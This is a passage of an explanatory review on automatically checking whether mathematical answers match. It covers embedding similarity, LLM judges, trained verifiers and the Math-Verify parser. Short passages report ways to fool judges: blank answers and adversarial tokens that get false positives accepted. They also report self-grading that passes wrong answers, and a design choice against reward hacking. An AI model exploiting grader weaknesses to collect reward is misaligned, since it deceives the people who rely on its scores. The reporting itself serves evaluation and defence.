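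The best model did much better when it only had to rank two readings of the same formula, putting the right one higher in 91% of cases. Similarity scores vary from formula to formula, so a wrong reading of one can score higher than a right reading of another. A checker that uses one threshold for all answers therefore faces a harder task, on which the model scored 0.73. The models tested are no longer new, and Bleckmann and Tschisgale regard their result as a lower bound because they removed the sentences around each formula.

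### MELD: the same mathematics in different words

Ye, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?*, asked whether newer models recognise equivalence between whole statements. Their dataset MELD (Mathematically Equivalent but Lexically Different Pairs) contains 270 pairs of statements, 30 for each of nine pairings of fields, such as graph theory and linear algebra. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the pairs. The researchers edited them by hand to make the wording in each pair less alike, and GPT-5.5 checked that both statements in each pair were valid and equivalent.

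One pair of equivalent expressions in MELD gives two definitions of the identity map. In set theory, it is the function from A to A that sends every a to itself. In category theory, which studies objects and the arrows between them, it is the arrow that leaves every other arrow unchanged when composed with it. The second definition covers much more than sets and reduces to the first only when the arrows are functions, so "equivalent" in MELD is looser than "equal for every permitted value".

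For each statement, Ye and colleagues ranked the others by closeness and recorded where its partner came.

| Model | Partner ranked first | Partner in top ten | Average rank of partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 2.8% | 19.3% | 94.7 |
| KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B | 10.4% | 48.9% | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 13.7% | 58.5% | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 17.0% | 63.0% | 16.1 |
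| harrier-oss-v1-27b | 19.4% | 63.9% | 15.2 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 25.0% | 77.4% | 10.3 |
| MathLeap-Qwen-8B | 27.2% | 78.0% | 9.7 |
| MathLeap-Octen-8B | 28.9% | 77.2% | 9.3 |

Random guessing among 539 other statements would put the partner first about 0.2% of the time, so the models do pick up some of the mathematics. But even the best existing model ranked a different statement first three times out of four. A plot of the vectors for one pair of fields suggests this happened because the models grouped statements by field. Statements about vector spaces formed one cluster and statements about modules (a generalisation of vector spaces) formed another, so equivalent partners ended up in different clusters.

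The researchers tried to fix this with the two MathLeap models. They retrained the Qwen and Octen models on 118,334 entries from mathlib, a library of mathematics in the proof-checking language Lean, to give similar embeddings to the formal and plain-English versions of the same statement. This helped on MELD, but both models got worse at finding duplicate questions on the website MathOverflow. Ye and colleagues also tried training the models to separate statements from near-misses, which look like the original but mean something different. Scores fell, so they left the near-misses out. This is a concern for using such a model as a checker, because most of a checker's hard cases are near-misses.

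### A reversed inequality

The 2026 benchmark *MathNet* (unrelated to the formula-reading work of the same name in the previous section) deliberately includes problems that look similar but are not equivalent. Its motivating example is x²+y²=1, which is equivalent to √(a²+b²)=1 after renaming the variables, but not to x+y=1. Retrieval models often rank a problem containing x+y=1 as closer to the original than one containing the equivalent equation.

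Gemini 3 Flash wrote equivalent versions of 15,000 olympiad problems at three levels of disguise, along with near-misses in which a small edit changes the mathematics. The test is to find a problem's equivalent version among 117,088 texts. At the heaviest disguise, none of seven embedding models ranked it first for more than 0.01% of the problems, although the best model ranked it in the top ten for 53.67%.

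Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, examined these failures on 500 of the problems. One problem asks for all positive integers n such that

√(x−1) + √(x−2) + … + √(x−n) < x

holds for every real x ≥ n. These are the texts that came closest to it:

| Rank | Cosine similarity | Text | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8599 | same text with < reversed to > | no |
| 2 | 0.8396 | the sum replaced with a product | no |
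| 3 | 0.8311 | a more heavily reworded version | yes |
| 4 | 0.8208 | n renamed m, the sum written with Σ | yes |
| 5 | 0.8157 | square roots changed to cube roots | no |
| 6–10 | 0.75–0.79 | unrelated problems | no |

The answer to the original problem is n = 1 and n = 2. The reversed problem has no solution, because for large x the left side grows only like √x and falls below x. No threshold separates the equivalent problems from the others. One low enough to accept the true reformulation at 0.8208 also accepts the reversed inequality and the product, and one above 0.8599 rejects everything. The scores are also close together, with only 0.07 between the best match and an unrelated problem.

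The example is typical of the benchmark. In 95.2% to 99.8% of the misses, depending on the model and the level of disguise, the text that ranked first shared more wording with the query than the correct text did.

Rashid and Kellis also found that thresholds may not carry over between servers. They ran the same Qwen3 embedding model on two services and compared the vectors for 500 identical texts. The average similarity was 0.9947 instead of 1. That difference is about as large as the gap in the table between the true reformulation at rank 4 and the cube-root version at rank 5, so switching providers could change a checker's verdict.

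### Does the follow-up undercut MELD?

A language model wrote both MELD and the *MathNet* retrieval test, so a high score may reflect familiarity with machine-written text. Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*. They trained small embedding models on pairs made in the same way as each benchmark, then tested them on human-written olympiad problems that different countries had printed in different languages.

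The result casts doubt on the *MathNet* test. Training a model on pairs written with the test's published prompt raised how often it ranked a correct match first from 8.32% to 62.38% on the easy level, but lowered it from 84.73% to 66.26% on the human-written duplicates.

MELD fares much better. Its prompt is unpublished, so Habibullah and colleagues reconstructed the procedure from its description and had a different company's model write the pairs. Training on 3,150 rows of this data raised the MELD score by 26.97 points, more than tripling it. The researchers had predicted that the trained model would also score lower on the human-written duplicates, but its score there rose to 90.67%. Most of the gain therefore seems to reflect real skill at recognizing the same mathematics in different wordings.

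The follow-up mostly supports MELD as a test but changes how to interpret the low scores. A model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the best 8-billion-parameter MathLeap model after a little training of the right kind, which suggests that the other models scored poorly because nobody had trained them for the task. MELD may still partly reward machine-written style. A model trained on machine rewrites of competition problems beat one trained on SymPy-verified pairs by 9.45 points on MELD, and Habibullah and colleagues don't know whether that lead would hold on human-written text.

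SymPy proved each positive example in the verified pairs equivalent to its source, and a numerical counterexample showed that each negative example was not. Training on these pairs still lowered the model's score on human-written duplicates to 56.52%. The edits left the surrounding prose unchanged, so the model learned little about rewording from them, and its English-only training may have weakened its ability to match across languages.

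All of this evidence is indirect for answer checking, because none of these studies compares one bare formula with another. MELD compares whole definitions and theorems, the *MathNet* studies compare whole problems, and Bleckmann and Tschisgale compare a formula with words. The bias towards similar wording might be weaker for short answers, where a reversed inequality is a larger share of the text than in a long problem.

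### Models trained on equivalent expressions

A few research groups have trained embeddings on expressions alone, using equivalence as the training signal. An early paper, *Learning Continuous Semantic Representations of Symbolic Expressions* (2016), presented EqNet, a model trained on Boolean formulas and polynomials. The models it was compared with tended to confuse expressions that differed in one or two deeply nested symbols. EqNet confused fewer expressions, and those it did confuse looked less alike. SemEmb (2023) learned from pairs of equivalent expressions that SymPy generated.

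Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *E-Gen* that such pairs vary too little, because SymPy tends to go straight to a simplified form. They instead used an e-graph, a data structure that stores many equivalent expressions by grouping interchangeable parts. Starting from (x+8)−8, one rule adds x+(8−8) to the graph, the next replaces 8−8 with 0, and another reduces x+0 to x. The graph keeps all these forms. They applied about 800 rules to some 5,000 starting expressions, which produced clusters averaging 102 equivalent forms.

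Zheng and colleagues trained one model to write an equivalent expression when given another. Two more used contrastive learning, which pulls equivalent expressions together and pushes others apart by minimising

L = −ln [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s⁻/τ)) ]

where s⁺ is the similarity to an equivalent expression, s⁻ the similarity to a non-equivalent one, and τ a constant that sets how sharply differences count. The loss is small when s⁺ is much larger than s⁻.

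| Test | Writing model | Best contrastive model | SemEmb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting 8,077 expressions into 279 clusters | 96.72% | 97.61% | 37.70% |
| Picking the equivalent among seven, six of them look-alikes | 76.41% | 50.36% | 28.62% |

The results in the first row are impressive, but the test in the second row is much closer to what a checker does. For the derivative of 2x + sin(x−4)/6, the right choice is 2 + cos(x−4)/6, and the wrong ones include 2 + cos(x/4)/6. Random guessing would score 14%. The contrastive models probably did worse here because their training drew non-equivalent examples at random from other clusters, so they rarely had to separate expressions that look alike.

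Zheng and colleagues also used cosine similarity as a checker. In worked derivations, they flagged a step as a mistake if its similarity to the previous step fell below a threshold set from correct derivations. Of 18,462 steps, 2,974 contained mistakes. The writing model accepted 94.69% of the correct steps and 18.39% of the wrong ones. Of the steps it accepted, 96.40% were correct, but that share was so high only because most steps were correct to begin with. With the same error rates, it would drop to about 84% on a benchmark where half the answers are wrong.

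The training data also groups together expressions with different domains. One cluster contains both tanh(3x+4) − 6 and tanh(3/csc(sin⁻¹(x)) + 4) − 6. Over the real numbers, these match only for x between −1 and 1, except at 0, where csc is undefined. A model trained on such clusters learns to ignore the domain condition that determines whether the expressions in pair D are equivalent.

Training a model to give equivalent expressions similar embeddings doesn't necessarily help with other tasks either. Fan, Prugel-Bennett and Middleton (2026), in *Enhancing Transformer Representations of Symbolic ODE Expressions*, trained models to solve differential equations and added a contrastive loss for copies with the terms of a sum or product swapped. Accuracy rose by 0.3 points in one model and fell by 1.0 in another, and they estimated random variation on the test at about half a point. Adding the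 swapped copies to the training data instead worked better, raising the first model's accuracy by 2.0 points.

### Matching words, not formulas

Embeddings have a modest use in answer checking. *Automated Evaluation of LLMs for Math Benchmark* (2025) describes a grader for a 105-question test. A language model extracts the final answer, fixed rules turn number words into digits and standardise fractions, and the program compares the resulting text. It uses cosine similarity between embeddings only to match different wordings of the same answer, such as "infinity" and "infinite". The developers report that this step recovered a further 15% of correct answers that the rules had missed, but they don't say how many wrong answers it accepted.

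Even for verbal answers, the similarity threshold needs care, because "increasing" and "decreasing" appear in the same sentences and so can have similar embeddings, though they are opposite answers. If there are only a few possible verbal answers, a hand-written list of synonyms does the same job without that risk. If there are many, it is safer to send a pair with high similarity to a stronger check than to accept it as equivalent. Answers containing a formula should skip the embedding test.

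## Asking a language model whether two answers match

An LLM judge takes the text of both answers and writes a verdict, so it has access to details, such as a reversed inequality, that can be lost when an embedding model compresses each answer into a vector. It can multiply out a bracket, check the problem for a convention, or allow for a missing unit. It can also get the algebra wrong, and it may give a different verdict on the same pair if run again.

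### What the judge receives and returns

The simplest prompt contains the two answers and a request for "yes" or "no". That isn't enough for pair D, √(x²) and x, because the verdict depends on whether the problem allows negative x. Many prompts therefore include the problem too. *Sherpa* (2026), which trains language models to teach, gives the judge the task, the reference answer and the student's extracted answer, and the judge returns only "true" or "false". The prompt instructs the judge to ignore a function name on the left of an equation if the right-hand sides match. Ignoring the left-hand side works for f(x) = x+1 against x+1 but would wrongly reject the pendulum equations in pair C, so the judge must work out whether the left-hand side is only a label.

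The judge in *StudyBench* (2026), which grades physics and astronomy problems, also receives the official solution and the student's full solution. The extra text can clarify what a symbol means, but it can also lead the judge to reward good reasoning that ends in a wrong number, so the prompt specifies that a correct derivation with an incorrect final value is incorrect. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) instead withholds the model's reasoning from the judge to avoid bias. *CorpusQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about very large document collections, gives the judge the problem but tells it not to solve it. Otherwise, the judge might compare the answer with its own solution instead of the reference.

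The order of the output also matters. A language model generates each token from only the text before it, so an explanation written after the verdict can't change it. Pair E, e^((ln x − 2 ln 2)/2) against √x/2, takes several steps of algebra to check, and a judge that must start with "yes" or "no" can't write any of them down first. The prompt in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) lists rules with examples, such as n(n+1)/2 being equivalent to n²/2 + n/2, then asks for an analysis followed by a verdict in a box. A program still has to extract that verdict, which is a smaller version of the extraction problem.

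Some researchers run the same prompt several times and take the majority verdict. This makes the judge's more common verdict even more likely, whether or not it is correct. If a judge gets a particular pair right on 70% of independent runs, a majority of three is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. If the judge gets the pair right on only 30% of runs, the majority is right 21.6% of the time.

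A 2025 experiment on college algebra found that this can bring little improvement. Three OpenAI models judged 18,000 hand-graded worked solutions to 20 questions. The prompt contained the solution and the correct answer, but not the question, and allowed only "True" or "False" as a reply.

| Judge | Agreement with people, one verdict | Agreement, majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.64% | 91.93% |
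| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.42% | 94.47% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 92.26% | 93.07% |

Collecting ten times as many verdicts improved the results by between 0.05 and 1.29 percentage points. On one question, people had marked 16.78% of the solutions correct, while GPT-4o accepted 44.33% with one verdict and 45.11% with ten. GPT-4o made the same mistake on nearly every run, so more voting would not have removed it. Switching to GPT-4.1-nano, which accepted about 20%, helped much more.

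### Correct answers that symbolic checkers reject

The main argument for judges is that mathematics has more notations than anyone can write rules for. Yosef, Anschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation*, present correct answers that symbolic comparison rejects in two popular software frameworks, Lighteval and SimpleRL, and report clear improvements with an LLM judge. ScienceToStartup's *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation*, a summary page about the paper, reproduces one of the examples:

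- one answer: I(0)e^(−t/RC)
- the other: I(t) = I₀e^(−t/RC)

Both expressions describe a current that dies away in a circuit with a resistor and a capacitor. Setting t = 0 in the second gives I(0) = I₀, so the two agree. The symbolic checker rejected the match, which the page attributes to the equation format. Even without the "I(t) =", a program that treats I(0) and I₀ as unrelated symbols would not find the expressions equal. The subscript convention is common in physics textbooks and will have appeared many times in a language model's training data.

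A collection of failures shows that symbolic checkers make such mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often they do, or how many wrong answers the judge accepts. A fairer comparison runs both kinds of checker on the same labelled cases. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) does this with Math-Verify and 13 model judges on 168 cases. When Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, o3 was more likely to be right.

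Some projects send the judge only the answers that an earlier check has rejected. In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026), that earlier check is based on SymPy.

### How often general models agree with people

Shojaee and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare only the shapes of formulas, and had it write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Two of the researchers tested it by independently judging 130 sampled problems. GPT-4o gave the same verdict as they did on 123 (94.6%).

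With only 130 problems, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 97%. It also matters whether the seven disagreements were false positives or false negatives. The best equation-discovery system found 35 (31.5%) of the benchmark's 111 transformed physics equations. At the same error rate, GPT-4o would misjudge about six of the 111, and if most of those were false positives, the system's score would be noticeably too high.

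For a long time, few benchmarks tested whether a judge could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, because most tested whether it could predict which of two responses people preferred. An early exception was Toloka's *μ-MATH*, a set of 1,084 labelled solutions to 271 tasks from U-MATH, a benchmark of university mathematics.

Raz, Shalyt and colleagues (2025), in *From Euler to AI*, tried much harder equivalences. They collected formulas for π from research papers and wrote an algorithm that proves when one formula can be transformed into another. Two of the sums in their collection look unrelated:

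- n!/(3·5·…·(2n+1)), summed from n = 0
- 2ⁿ/(n·C(2n, n)), summed from n = 1, where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n

Both start 1 + 1/3 + 2/15 and add up to π/2. Writing out the factorials shows that they agree term by term.

Raz and colleagues gave two language models ten pairs of formulas whose equivalence the algorithm had proved. GPT-4o detected one of the ten relations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview detected eight. A manual check found two correct proofs from GPT-4o and five from Gemini, so Gemini recognised at least three relations without being able to prove them. This is a concern when a model is used as a judge, because a correct verdict doesn't mean that its reasoning would hold up on the next pair. All ten pairs were equivalent, so the test measures only recall, and a program that always answered "equivalent" would have detected all ten.

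The gap between one and eight is also a reason to be cautious about old error rates, since many published figures come from using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the judge. More recently, *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (November 2026) tested its LLM grader on 473 constructed cases from AIME, MATH and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The grader received the problem, the reference answer and the candidate answer, and made three mistakes, all on blank answers.

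Most of these cases were easy, though, such as exact copies, plainly different answers, whole numbers that were off by one and answers with a stray full stop. Only 14 were MATH answers in a different notation. The grader got all 14 right, but a judge that fails on 19% of such pairs would still get 14 out of 14 about one time in twenty.

Current models are far better at algebra than GPT-4o, so they should make fewer mistakes on pairs like E. That won't settle questions of convention, such as whether 6.28318 counts as 2π, and the prompts contradict each other on those questions.

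### Models trained to judge

Calling a large commercial model for every answer is slow and costs money, so several groups have trained small models only to judge answers. For *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected answers from 19 language models on 24 datasets. GPT-4o labelled every answer with two different prompts. In the training set, people then checked the harder mathematics and the answers whose two labels disagreed. They also checked every item in the two test sets. To teach the models about notation, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each mathematical reference answer in three to five equivalent forms.

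They trained 14 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Unlike Math-Verify, these models read the whole response, so one model both extracts the answer and compares it. The table gives results for mathematics questions only. F1 is 2PR/(P+R), where P is precision and R is recall.

| Checker | Accuracy, familiar datasets | Accuracy, new datasets | F1, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 86.70% | 87.68% | 64.18% |
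| CompassJudger-1-32B, an earlier trained judge | 84.30% | 84.91% | 72.05% |
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 95.80% | 94.76% | 87.91% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 95.88% | 94.71% | 88.34% |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.64% | 91.94% | 80.00% |
| xVerify, 14 billion parameters | 96.22% | 95.74% | 90.20% |

The accuracy figures for the new datasets make the checkers look better than they are. Accuracy and F1 together imply that only about a fifth of the mathematics answers in these datasets were correct, so a program that rejected every answer would be right nearly 80% of the time. F1, which ignores correct rejections, separates the checkers much more clearly. Math-Verify probably scored lower partly because it had trouble extracting the final answers, since many of the responses were long and full of intermediate results.

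Reasoning first made almost no difference to how well GPT-4o graded, but it raised the cost of grading the familiar test set (all subjects, 6,122 answers) from $13.09 to $20.15. The pairs may have been too easy for reasoning to matter, or GPT-4o may have reasoned badly.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, built their training data by filtering out easy responses. They had three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model judge each of more than 1.3 million responses, and discarded those on which all three agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the rest under several prompts. Responses on which its verdicts agreed went into the training pool. People labelled the others, most of which became the test set, VerifierBench.

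This process turned up more than 30 recurring kinds of error. One is accepting an equivalent answer that isn't in the form the question requires. Another is that when the reference lists several acceptable answers, a judge may require the response to match all of them instead of just one. Liu and colleagues wrote templates for such errors and generated training examples from them. They also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite reference answers in other notations and checked the results with a symbolic algebra engine. The check matters because a wrong "equivalent" form in the training data teaches the judge to accept wrong answers. Chen and colleagues had relied on GPT-4o for their rewriting.

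CompassVerifier also has a third label, "invalid", for responses that break off, repeat themselves or refuse to answer. About 7% of VerifierBench falls into this group.

#### Strict and lenient judges

The best independent comparison of trained and general judges is by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyBench*. They collected 3,989 university-level and competition questions in four sciences, about 1,000 of them in mathematics, and had the reasoning model QwQ-32B answer them. Experts labelled each answer. The abstract's headline figure, an accuracy of 96.48% for a trained judge, is for chemistry. Mathematics was much harder. These are some of the mathematics results when the judge received the full response and could write up to about 4,000 tokens:

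| Judge | Type | Accuracy | Recall | Precision (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B-I | trained | 81.58% | 55.80% | 90% |
| general-verifier | trained | 68.77% | 88.12% | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | general | 85.39% | 80.11% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | general | 74.67% | 70.72% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | general | 77.88% | 47.51% | 85% |

The last column is a rough calculation. All the recall figures are consistent with 362 correct answers among the roughly 1,000, so xVerify-8B-I accepted 202 correct answers and rejected 160. Its accuracy implies about 184 mistakes, so it also accepted about 24 wrong answers. Of the roughly 226 answers it accepted, 202 were correct, or about 89%.

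The xVerify model family scored around 96% on mathematics in its own developers' test but 82% on *VerifyBench*, where the answers are more varied and all come from models that xVerify's training data didn't include. On *VerifyBench*, xVerify rejected almost half the correct answers and accepted very few wrong ones, while the general-verifier did nearly the reverse. The general-verifier is trained but lenient, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is general but, in this setting, stricter than either trained judge, so Li and colleagues' summary of trained judges as strict and general ones as lenient doesn't always hold. A larger model isn't always a better judge either, since Qwen3-32B did worse than Qwen3-14B.

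A review of such studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), concludes that model judges generally lean towards accepting answers. One exception, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. On hard items, accuracy falls by about 20 points for general models and about 8 points for the best systems.

### When the verdict changes

A language model's verdict on whether two answers match can depend on who asks, the order of the answers and how often the question is asked, even though none of these affects whether the answers are equivalent. Researchers have measured some of these effects much better than others.

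The most basic test is to run the same prompt twice and see whether the verdict changes. A language model usually picks each token at random according to its estimated probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Iwase and colleagues ran their judge with the same sampling settings as the model that wrote the answers, so its verdicts could vary. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* uses this setting on fixed hardware and describes the judge's output as "(almost) deterministic", but asserts this without measuring it. Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong, and GPT-4o's mistakes on the algebra question were highly repeatable.

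The clearest figure on how often a model changes its verdict between repeated runs comes from outside mathematics. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) asked models which of two edited images was better. Qwen3.5 reversed 10.5% of its verdicts when the researchers repeated identical prompts and 60.9% when they swapped the order of the images.

Other studies have found large order effects when models compare texts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) presented 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders, and *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) did the same with 1,200 pairs of summaries.

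| What the judge compared | Judge | Verdicts inconsistent after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, for quality | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 25.3% |
| Answers, for quality | Qwen3-4B | 44.4% |
| Answers, for quality | Llama3-8B | 76.2% |
| Summaries, for quality | GPT-OSS-120b | 24% |
| Summaries, for quality | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53% |

The bias also varies between closely related models. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured whichever response came first on 21 of 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 17.

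These rates can't be assumed to hold for answer checking. The judges had to choose the better of two options, and many of the options were probably close in quality, so a slight preference for the first position could decide the result. A judge of equivalence decides whether two answers match, and that question is the same in either order. Swapping the answers could still change the verdict, for example if the judge starts from whichever expression comes first and finds the algebra easier in one direction. Direct measurements of this effect for mathematical answers are scarce, though anyone with a judge and a few hundred pairs of answers could make one.

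A fair test swaps the order in which the two answers appear but keeps each answer's label. Most prompts label one answer as the reference, and swapping the labels can legitimately change the verdict. For example, if the reference is "64 square feet" and the response is "64", a prompt may allow the missing unit. With the labels swapped, the response has a unit that the reference lacks, which the prompt may not allow.

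A verdict that changes with the order of the answers may be unreliable. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts on pairs of responses with reference verdicts. The judges agreed with the reference on 60–69% of the pairs where order made no difference, but on only 47–51% of those where it did, about the same as guessing. A checker could therefore run both orders and return "undecided" when the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of model calls and lowers coverage, especially for judges whose verdicts change most often.

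The wording of the prompt has a better-documented effect on mathematical answers. Liu and colleagues couldn't find one prompt that worked on all their datasets. Many disagreements remained even after DeepSeek-V3 had judged the disputed responses with several prompts. For a Chinese question set, they had to write separate prompts in Chinese. *Rethinking LLM Judges*, which tests the grading of full competition solutions, found that letting a judge reason freely often made its grades less consistent without significantly improving them. Giving the reasoning a fixed structure restored consistency and often improved agreement with human graders. This is a reason to prefer prompts that set out the steps of the comparison over prompts that just ask for an explanation.

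Technical settings can matter as much as wording. When Li and colleagues limited the output to 8 tokens, the Qwen3 models returned no valid verdicts, because they write their reasoning first and reached the limit before giving an answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered under both the short and the long limit, with almost the same accuracy in mathematics (78.18% and 77.88%), but its recall was 91.99% with the short limit and 47.51% with the long one. If these figures are correct, the judge went from very lenient to very strict because of a setting that should hardly affect a one-word answer. They may also be misprints, since the recall figures for the smallest and largest xVerify models are swapped between the two tables that report these results, which looks like a copying error.

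Judges may become less reliable as expressions get longer, since every extra term is another chance to drop a sign, but the evidence is indirect. Li and colleagues varied the length of the response rather than the length of the expressions. Giving xVerify-9B-C the full response, 4,553 tokens on average, instead of only the boxed answer raised its overall accuracy from 89.07% to 90.96%. To isolate the effect of expression length, a researcher would have to lengthen both answers with the same kind of algebra and see whether accuracy falls. SymPy could generate such pairs by expanding products with more and more factors.

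### Judges that make the same mistakes

If one judge is unreliable, you can ask several different models and take a vote, which works well when their mistakes are independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far from independent these mistakes are, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation φ between their errors. It is 0 if one judge's mistakes give no information about the other's, and 1 if they always fail on the same items. With k judges and an average correlation φ̄, the panel is worth

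n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/φ̄, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it seemed. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items, and about 9% of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, unanimous mistakes would almost never happen. Liu and colleagues discarded items as "trivial" when three Qwen models agreed on them. Three sizes of one model family are likely to share mistakes, so all three may have been wrong on some of the discarded items.

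Kohli's test used natural language inference, where the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people, and people often disagree about such sentences. Mathematical equivalence has a definite answer once the specification is fixed, so the figure of 2.18 may not apply to it. The judges' errors could be less correlated on algebra, where slips are partly random, and more correlated on conventions, because the judges learned the same ones from similar text.

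Newer models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges and found an average correlation of 0.21, which means the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, even between providers. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only if the analysis ignored the shared errors.

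Shared error is most extreme when a model judges its own answers. A model that treats √(x²) as equal to x for all real x will write x as its answer and then, as the judge, accept x as a match for √(x²). Alwani and Wang tested a similar setup in *Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning*, where one model wrote both a solution and the assertions that check it. The checks passed wrong answers at a rate of 13.8% on MATH-500. The rate rose from 1.4% on the easiest problems to 30.8% on the hardest, where checking is most needed.

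The risk is smaller when a reference answer exists, because the judge can compare against something correct. Iwase and colleagues used each evaluated model as its own judge, which they call a known limitation. They re-scored the same answers with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to test whether their comparisons between methods still held. An outside judge is a sensible precaution and makes scores easier to compare, because when every model grades itself, a difference between two scores may reflect a difference between the judges.

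### Responses that contain no answer

A language model asked to judge a blank or a stray colon still has to give a verdict, and sometimes that verdict is "correct". A symbolic checker can't parse such input and returns no match. *Checking the Checkers* collects experiments in which researchers replaced the answer with a single symbol or a generic phrase that might open a worked solution. The false positive rate is the share of these responses that the judge accepted.

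| Judge | Average false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% |
| o1 | 6.0% |

The highest false positive rate in a single case was 95.1%, and larger judges were not reliably safer. Attackers can fool judges more often by using the judge's output probabilities to find tokens that favour a positive verdict. With this method, the false positive rate exceeded 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, although the tokens were often unrealistic. With more natural tokens, the rate was 27.5–58% for judges built on Llama and at most 23% for those built on Qwen or Gemma. Judges that output a score directly, without writing text, were robust to simple patterns that fooled text-writing judges in up to 77.9% of cases.

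These are mostly older models. The newer grader in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* did far better, but its three mistakes in November 2026 were still of this kind. It accepted 3 of the test's 100 blank answers. That project's software marks blank answers as incorrect without running the grader. Similar rules can catch a lone punctuation mark or a response with no mathematical content before the judge runs, and they take almost no compute.

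## Translating LaTeX into a form a computer can manipulate

An LLM judge can work directly on the text of an answer, but a computer algebra system needs an expression tree, which a program called a parser builds from the text. Language models usually write formulas in LaTeX, which describes how a formula looks on the page, and formulas with different meanings can look the same. If the parser builds the wrong tree, the system can give the wrong verdict even when its algebra is correct.

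### From a string to a tree

Take `\frac{\sqrt{x}}{2}`, the second expression in pair E. The parser first splits the string into pieces such as `\frac`, `{` and `\sqrt`. It then matches the pieces against a grammar, a list of rules for building formulas. One rule turns `\frac` and the two groups in braces after it into a division, and another turns `\sqrt` and its group into a square root. SymPy has no separate operation for either. It stores a square root as a power of 1/2, and in the tests for SymPy's LaTeX parser, `\frac{7}{3}` becomes 7 times 3 to the power −1. By the same pattern, √x/2 becomes:

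```
product
├─ power
│  ├─ x
│  └─ 1/2
└─ power
   ├─ 2
   └─ −1
```

SymPy's documentation page *Parsing* labels its LaTeX parser experimental. Math-Verify uses a different parser, latex2sympy2_extended, whose feature list includes matrices and unions of sets (Kydlíček, 2026, *latex2sympy2-extended 1.11.0*).

### Math-Verify step by step

According to its documentation, Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* library starts with a list of search patterns, ordered from the most specific answer format to the most general. It tries later matches in the response before earlier ones, and normally returns the first match it can convert into a SymPy object. If it can't convert the final formula, it can therefore return an earlier formula from the working.

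The LaTeX extractor only searches between markers such as dollar signs or inside `\boxed`, so it extracts nothing from a bare `x = 1`. A second extractor searches for plain expressions such as `1/2`.

Next comes normalisation, which removes styling commands such as `\mathrm`, drops units and repairs malformed fractions. The parser then converts the cleaned string, turning 10% into 0.1 and "x = 1" into 1 along the way. The type of the result determines how Math-Verify compares it with the reference:

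| Type | Comparison | Example of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Number | equal within a chosen precision | 0.333333 and 1/3 |
| Expression | same tree, or the difference simplifies to 0 | a + b and b + a |
| Inequality | same relation, with the sides in either order | a < 2 and 2 > a |
| Set | same elements | {1,3} ∪ {2,4} and {1,2,3,4} |
| Matrix | same shape and equal entries | 2×2 matrices with equal entries |

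Math-Verify's comparison isn't symmetric. If the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2, it accepts the interval (1, 2), but if the reference is the interval, it rejects the inequality by default. Hugging Face designed it this way because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise earn a reward by copying the inequality from the question. In a majority vote, neither answer is the reference, so the count can depend on which answer the program passes in first.

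Hugging Face also recommends turning off the repair of malformed operators during training, so that a model has to write valid LaTeX to earn its reward. A benchmark that tests only whether the mathematics is right can leave it on.

### One notation, several meanings

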